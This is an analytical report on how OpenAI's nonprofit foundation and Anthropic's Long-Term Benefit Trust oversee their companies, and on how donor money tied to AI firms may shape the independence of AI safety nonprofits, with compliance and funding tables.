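Not For Private Gain also criticised the rules OpenAI was working under. OpenAI's safety framework, last revised in April 2025, was supposed to set out safeguards for models with critical capabilities before any model reached that level. OpenAI judged that its Astra model had critical hacking ability before it had added those safeguards. In May 2026 it had also published a second, narrower framework to satisfy Californian and European law. The original framework provides for outside testing, while the second says that OpenAI "may solicit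 and obtain input". California can fine OpenAI for breaking the second framework, so the stronger promises in the original are harder to enforce. In August OpenAI said it would adopt new safeguards, update the original framework and slow its training in the meantime.

### The first year of the agreement

Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI against 20 commitments in early September 2026.

| Verdict | Commitments | Example |
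|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The foundation still appoints and can remove directors |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Company and foundation leaders meet the attorneys general |
| Partly compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain | 1 | Committees made up only of independent directors |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission in safety decisions |
| Not yet due | 2 | Publishing a first annual report on the mission |

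Even these critics did not find a definite breach. The eight presumptions are more informative, because they show how little anyone outside OpenAI and the two state offices can check. The annual report could fill some of the gaps if OpenAI uses it to describe what the committee did as well as what the foundation gave away.

The other commitment not yet due was to appoint a second foundation director from outside the company's board. OpenAI met it on 9 September by appointing Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who had worked at the company years earlier. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, said OpenAI had done the bare minimum, since only two of the foundation's 11 directors now sit outside the company's board. It also suggested that the appointment may have been a public relations move, because it came during the uproar over Hugging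 Face.

Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI board seems more than symbolic. Campaigners had asked for an independent director with relevant expertise, and he joined the Safety and Security Committee, where he can use his. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

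The overlap between the two boards is still a problem. The other nine directors sit on both, so they owe a duty to the charity at one meeting and to a company with impatient investors at the next. They take yearly training on keeping the two duties separate, some of it from the company's own compliance chief. The foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but if all nine put the company first, they would have to use that power against themselves.

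Several directors also have outside business with OpenAI. Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a software company that is an OpenAI partner. The two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run businesses that are OpenAI customers. Directors who count as independent of management may therefore still profit when OpenAI grows faster, though this doesn't show that any particular deal was bad for OpenAI or its mission.

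The foundation will receive additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could also bias the committee towards speed.

The most serious complaint is probably about staffing. Critics found no sign that the foundation employs anybody to help oversee the company, although it has hired people to give away money. At the trial Taylor described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. That reasonably describes who does the technical work, but the foundation is supposed to check that work. Since the foundation's board makes the final decision on what resources it needs, the shortage suggests that it has not asked for more.

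The mission that binds OpenAI's directors is the one in the charity's certificate of incorporation, which the restructuring left unchanged. The Conversation reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement on its tax form for 2024, and *OpenAI Report Card* treats this as removing safety from the mission. The shorter wording may reveal something about OpenAI's priorities, but it did not change the directors' duties.

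OpenAI's defence rests on what it has done since the summer. It slowed training after the attack, appointed Christiano and asked California for a stronger safety law with independent audits. In November it let in outside assessors under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These are real steps, and some go beyond the memorandum. But most of them came after an incident that the foundation's oversight had failed to prevent, and OpenAI has not shown that the foundation was responsible for any of them except Christiano's appointment to its own board.

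### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave an outside body power over its board without putting a charity in charge. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust and gave it a single special share that lets it elect directors. The trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries, and it has no claim on Anthropic's profits. Anthropic intends to have five trustees, with experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The trustees choose their own successors. The current chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health.

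By October 2026 the trust was entitled to elect four of the seven directors. But loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four seats was empty and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the casting vote in a tie. Amodei and the two other shareholder-elected directors could therefore have outvoted the trust's three. The trust could have ended this advantage at any time by filling the empty seat.

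Anthropic said in 2023 that large enough majorities of its shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. loops found no such provision in the company's certificate of incorporation, which suggests that the details are in the trust agreement. Anthropic has not published that agreement, so outsiders cannot tell how large a majority is needed or which shareholders could assemble one.

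### After the share offering

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. It sold shares at $83 each on 18 November, and trading began the next day, according to *Anthropic IPO & Cap Table* (Negi, 2026). *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that the prospectus describes five classes of share, only one of which the public can buy.

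| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share |
| F | A company through which the seven co-founders vote | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only |
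| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires it |

The trust kept its main power, which is to replace a majority of Anthropic's directors. It still cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explained, but the directors can. Its minor role in approving releases depends on Anthropic's safety policy, which the board can change.

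The seven co-founders gained the most from the new arrangement. Together they hold 50.1% of the votes, and issuing new shares does not dilute this. Each has one vote on how to use that joint share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so presumably any four of them can decide a general shareholder vote. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

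In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to resign en masse and defeated a board they had no legal right to overrule. Anthropic's rules provide a legal way to do something similar, by allowing a vote to overrule its trust. An orderly vote is better than a threat of mass resignation, and it could correct a serious mistake by the trust. But the people who can overrule the trust are also the ones most likely to disagree with it about slowing down.

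When most of the founders have gone, their special share will disappear and the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust will then be the strongest single force in the company. This change could take decades, but Anthropic expects the most dangerous period of AI development to come within a few years.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
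|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Charity | Purpose trust, not a charity |
| Financial stake | About a quarter of the company | None |
| Directors it chooses | All | A majority |
| What directors weigh in safety decisions | Only the mission | Shareholders' interests, the public benefit purpose and the people affected |
| Power to halt a release | Yes, through its committee | Mainly through the directors it elects |
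| Who can work against it | Shareholders, by removing up to a third of the company's board a year | Founders and employees acting together |
| Who can enforce its duties | Two attorneys general | Anthropic and groups of its larger shareholders |

OpenAI's foundation is formally stronger than Anthropic's trust in nearly every respect. It has delayed models at least twice, and there is no public record of the trust doing the same. The trust is more independent, because its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, while nine of the foundation's 11 directors also govern the company they oversee. However, nobody can easily check how the trustees use that independence, because no state official supervises the trust as a charity.

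thezvi doubts that the trust is a safety body at all, and sees it as a good governance board of the ordinary kind. The directors it has chosen fit that description. They include Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official whom the trust also elected, make up the board's safety and risk committee. They have run large organisations and can ask managers hard questions, but neither has Christiano's knowledge of how AI systems fail.

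If the trust tried to slow Anthropic down, investors would have less leverage than OpenAI's investors had in 2023. Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so it could survive for some time without new money. Staff could still leave, and a cautious board would inherit the company's agreements to spend $111 billion on computing power from Google and $110 billion on computing power from Amazon. Anthropic owes that money whether or not it trains another model.

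## Who funds the nonprofits, and what that does to their independence

The Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 reports income of $9.0 million and spending of $8.4 million, more than two-thirds of it on staff. In 2023 the Partnership spent $1.5 million more than it received. At the end of 2024 it had net assets of $7.2 million, enough to cover about ten months of spending. By comparison, Anthropic has agreed to pay Amazon $110 billion for computing power, about 13,000 times what the Partnership spent in 2024.

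The Partnership on AI reports that companies provided 53% of its income in 2025 and philanthropy provided the rest. If the share was the same in 2024, companies gave about $4.8 million that year. If they all left at once, the Partnership could replace that money from its reserves for about 18 months, provided its donors let it spend the reserves freely. It could probably survive losing one company, unless that company gives far more than the others. A company acting alone may therefore have less financial power over the Partnership than the 53% suggests.

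The Future of Life Institute hardly needs company money. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million. With a gift of that size, the institute can criticise any company without worrying about next year's income. It also has less need to persuade anyone else that its work is worth funding.

Most other AI safety groups depend on a few large donors. The biggest is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It supports Redwood Research with a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, reported funding $51 million of grants in 2024. Humanity AI, a group of ten American foundations that includes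 Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years in October 2025. Its subjects include democracy, education and work, and it focuses less on human extinction than Tallinn and Coefficient do.

| Money | Amount | Multiple of the Partnership's 2024 income |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, income in 2024 | $9.0 million | 1 |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research | $36 million | 4 |
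| OpenAI Foundation, grants in 2025 | $41 million | 4.5 |
| Jaan Tallinn, grants in 2024 | $51 million | 6 |
| Humanity AI, yearly average | $100 million | 11 |
| Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute | $665.8 million | 74 |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue, at its November 2026 rate | about $50 billion | 5,500 |
| Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 | $81.3 billion | 9,000 |

The nonprofit funding in the table totals about $900 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's contract with Amazon. A nonprofit doesn't need to match a developer's budget, because testing a model costs much less than training one. But with a gap this large, a gift that is trivial for a developer could transform the nonprofit that receives it.

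### How money can influence a judgement

A donor can influence a nonprofit most directly by declining to renew a grant. The donor does not need to threaten this, because the staff know who pays their salaries. An evaluator that depends on one large grant has reason to think about how its donor will react to a report, even if the donor has never commented on one.

A donor may also own shares in the company the nonprofit examines. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested early in Anthropic. Tallinn has described his policy roughly as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He accepts that this can be fairly criticised, but says prominent founders would have raised the money without him. Anthropic could probably do so today, but this was less obvious in 2021, when the company was new.

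Bass (2026), a hostile critic writing on X, said that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, held more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock. Bass argued that groups which fund METR would collapse if Anthropic did, and concluded that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". That is literally false, since METR takes no money from AI companies. The claim about the shares is more plausible, but the shares give a single grantee less reason to favour Anthropic than Bass suggests.

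Suppose the foundation holds $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock and gives away 5% of its value each year. If a damning report lowers the share price by 1%, the foundation loses $77 million on paper and cuts its annual grants by about $3.9 million. A group that receives 1% of those grants loses about $39,000 a year. It could lose far more by annoying the people who approve its grants, whether or not the donor owns any shares. The financial motive to soften a report would be stronger if its findings were serious enough to keep Anthropic's models off the market.

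Future grants may matter more than current ones. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation, into a public benefit fund. More than 60 current and former employees have separately pledged to give away a tenth of their wealth, according to Spear's' *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy*.

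Most of this money will presumably go to other causes, such as global health. But if 1% of the founders' pledge reached AI safety groups, they would receive about $1.1 billion, more than all the nonprofit money in the table. A group that hopes for a share has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic even before it receives any money, and this would not appear in any tax filing. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan concluded that independent scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This overstates the dependence of groups with other donors, such as the Future of Life Institute, but it is a risk for the rest.

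Jobs create a similar incentive. The field is small and the companies pay best, so a researcher who writes a harsh report about a developer may be criticising a future employer. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, left in 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He explained his decision at length in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). Such moves do not show that anyone's earlier work was biased. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, had registered for one conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate where donations do the most good. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined.

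Money can also influence which questions people study. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has argued for approaches that help companies reduce risk without slowing them down. A donor who agrees will fund better tests and safeguards, but may see no point in funding a campaign to stop development. Even if every study were honest and accurate, researchers would then know much more about how to make AI development safer than about whether to halt it.

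### The charge that safety groups spare Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and leaders of several campaign groups. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* noted that the statement was signed both by people who want faster AI development and by people who want to slow it down.

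The statement does not mention who funds safety groups, but the Center for AI Safety has argued separately that other groups spare Anthropic criticism because its staff and backers fund them. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has similarly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

The grant data give the charge some support. Coefficient is the largest donor in the field, and its main backer invested in Anthropic. One of Coefficient's founders, Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He has written that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofit that might review the company. Anthropic's safety policy says outside reviewers should have no financial interest in the company. A reviewer who owns no shares but hopes for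 donations from people who do would meet that condition and still have a reason to be lenient.

However, some groups have criticised Anthropic after taking money from these donors. Open Philanthropy gave about $9 million in 2022 and 2023 to the Center for AI Safety, which still organised the statement, and about $17 million in 2016 and 2021 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, whose executive director signed it. These grants are old, so they show that a group can accept the money and later criticise Anthropic, but they are weak evidence of how a group would act while waiting for its next payment.

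Encode is a better test of whether nonprofits stay independent of their funders. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile Stanford Review article that wrongly says Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, lists the institute and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund among Encode's donors. In October 2026 Encode's Nathan Calvin published a long list of complaints about Anthropic. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the list included $500 billion of deals for computing power, the end of the promise to pause, and a draft federal bill that would override significant parts of state law. Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had therefore helped to fund one of its most detailed critics.

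Evaluators have been more restrained. No one listed under the statement gives METR or Redwood Research as an affiliation. This is consistent with the charge, but also with the ordinary caution of organisations that want to look impartial and need companies to give them access. METR has questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports while agreeing that the risk was low, so it is willing to disagree with the company publicly on technical matters.

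Examples of outspoken grantees cannot settle whether funding affects nonprofits' independence, because donors can shape a field by choosing whom to support. Suppose a donor funds four of the five groups that want to work with Anthropic, and one of the five that want to stop it. Even if no group changes its opinion, 80% of the funded groups favour cooperation. To detect this, researchers would need to compare rejected applications with accepted ones, but donors rarely publish rejections. Elmore may be right about why PauseAI US got nothing, or Coefficient may have doubted that the group's campaign would work.

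Dario Amodei replied to Calvin by listing decisions that had disadvantaged Anthropic, including supporting California's SB 53, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. If those decisions impress safety groups, the groups may treat Anthropic more gently than its rivals because they think it behaves better. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers have ranked Anthropic first in every edition of its AI Safety Index, yet the institute's leaders signed the statement against the company, so a favourable comparison with other developers does not rule out harsh criticism.

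In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers the broader suspicion that companies promote warnings about AI for profit. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. He adds that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. These are good reasons to think that money did not create the concern about AI, but they don't show whether money affects which company the concerned people criticise.

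The charge seems more plausible as an explanation of which groups grow than of what any one group says. Disclosure helps readers judge for themselves. When Transformer, which covers AI policy, reported Elmore's complaint about Coefficient Giving, it disclosed in the same article that Coefficient is its main funder.

### The OpenAI Foundation as a donor

The nonprofit that controls OpenAI could soon give away more than any other funder of AI nonprofits. At the end of 2025 it held about $167 billion in the company, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It granted about $41 million in 2025 to more than 200 organisations, an average of roughly $200,000 each.

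| | Amount | Share of the $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Grants in 2025 | $41 million | 0.025% |
| Pledged for 2026, at least | $1 billion | 0.6% |
| A 5% payout, for comparison | $8.35 billion | 5% |

The comparison for 2025 is a little unfair because the foundation received its stake only in late October and cannot sell shares in a private company as easily as shares in a listed one. The $1 billion it has pledged for 2026 is 24 times what it gave in 2025 and twice what Humanity AI has promised over five years, but still a small part of what the foundation owns.

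American law requires a private foundation, usually a charity with one main source of money, to pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year. Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation files its tax returns as a public charity, which has no such minimum. If it lost that status, it might have to distribute more than $8 billion a year. It would also face a rule that generally stops a private foundation and its insiders from owning more than 20% of a company's voting shares. The foundation's stake of about a quarter in OpenAI exceeds that limit, so it has a strong reason to remain a public charity.

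A higher payout might not improve oversight. To give away $8 billion a year, the foundation would have to sell shares, which would reduce its stake in the company it is supposed to control. It would also become the largest donor to many of the groups best placed to criticise OpenAI. The groups in EyesOnOpenAI, which opposed the company's conversion to a for-profit, could now apply to the foundation for money, and some might hesitate to sign another critical letter.

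The foundation could reduce that worry by letting outsiders choose the recipients, or by openly funding groups that have criticised OpenAI. It also has a financial interest to manage, because every future grant depends on the value of OpenAI's shares.

### Advocacy that companies pay for

Companies also pay for campaigns directly. In late 2025 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed rival ballot measures in California on how chatbots should treat children. In January 2026 they combined their proposals, and OpenAI put $10 million, more than the Partnership on AI's income for 2024, into a coalition to support the combined measure.

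The arrangement could produce a good law. Common Sense gained money for a campaign that it might otherwise have lost to a much richer opponent, and OpenAI accepted rules it could have fought. But OpenAI also gained a say in the text and the support of a trusted organisation. A voter who sees an advertisement from a child-safety coalition will probably assume that parents or charities paid for it. The main concern is that the coalition, with one large donor, might find it hard to keep campaigning if legislators added a requirement that OpenAI disliked.

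Anthropic's gift to Public First Action raises the same concern, even though that group wants stricter rules. A large developer may sincerely support a safety law and also profit from the burden it puts on smaller rivals. When a company funds a group promoting a proposed law, the law's text is better evidence of whose interests it serves than the group's name.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Companies can also use questions about funding against their critics. In 2025, while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. The recipients included Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation and The Midas Project, a small watchdog group. A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Calvin at home during dinner.

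OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk, a competitor, was secretly backing its critics. It had some basis for asking, since Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case and Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million years earlier. But OpenAI also asked Encode for its private communications about SB 53, which had little to do with whether Musk was funding the group. Encode and The Midas Project both denied taking his money.

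The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the subpoena had made it difficult for the group to get insurance. A charity with a handful of staff may also have to put its other work aside to answer a demand that a company with billions in revenue can treat as routine legal work. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly said the episode "doesn't seem great". The subpoenas do not seem to have silenced their main targets, since Encode went on to help pass SB 53 and Johnston later signed the statement against Anthropic. Groups that received no subpoena may still have become more cautious, but that would be much harder to observe.

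With a public register of donors, OpenAI could have answered its legitimate question at far less cost, but most American charities can keep their large donors' names private. Groups that choose to publish their donors' names give opponents less reason to suspect a hidden backer, though they also expose those donors to harassment.

### Remedies

Unearmarked gifts, which a nonprofit can spend as it likes, are the simplest protection for its independence. The Partnership on AI takes its main company gifts on this basis, but a donor can still stop giving the next year. Multi-year gifts would protect a nonprofit more, and an endowment like Buterin's would protect it even more, although few donors will give up that much influence at once.

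METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment from AI companies. It can do this partly because it has other donors, including the Audacious Project, which raises money jointly from several philanthropists and awarded METR about $17 million in 2024. A nonprofit that bans company money also has to decide whether the ban covers gifts from the company's founders and employees. Anthropic's staff are likely to become some of the field's largest donors, so a ban that covers only the company's own money will exclude less and less of the money it was meant to keep out. A ban that also covered staff gifts would be expensive, and an evaluator that turned them down might lose its researchers to the companies.

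A pooled fund combines money from several donors and lets someone else choose the recipients. If one of ten equal donors leaves, the fund loses 10% of its income, whereas a charity with a single donor would lose everything. But if all ten hold Anthropic shares, a fall in the share price affects them all. Humanity AI is better diversified because several of its members are funded by fortunes made in older industries. Coefficient Giving is also diversifying by opening its funds to other donors, and says it has raised more than $300 million from them for global health. However, if the new donors to its AI work turn out to be Anthropic employees, they will do little to make it more independent of the company.

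Public money, such as METR's small contract with the European AI Office, does not depend on AI share prices. But a government can cut off a critic as easily as a company can, and a new administration may have different priorities. Governments also tend to share the cost, sometimes with AI companies. The alignment research fund that Britain's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 began with £15 million, and its backers included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business. A compulsory levy on developers would raise money from the same companies without letting any of them choose who receives it.

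Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so nonprofits have a few months to set rules on which gifts they will refuse. That will be easier before anyone has offered a particular sum.
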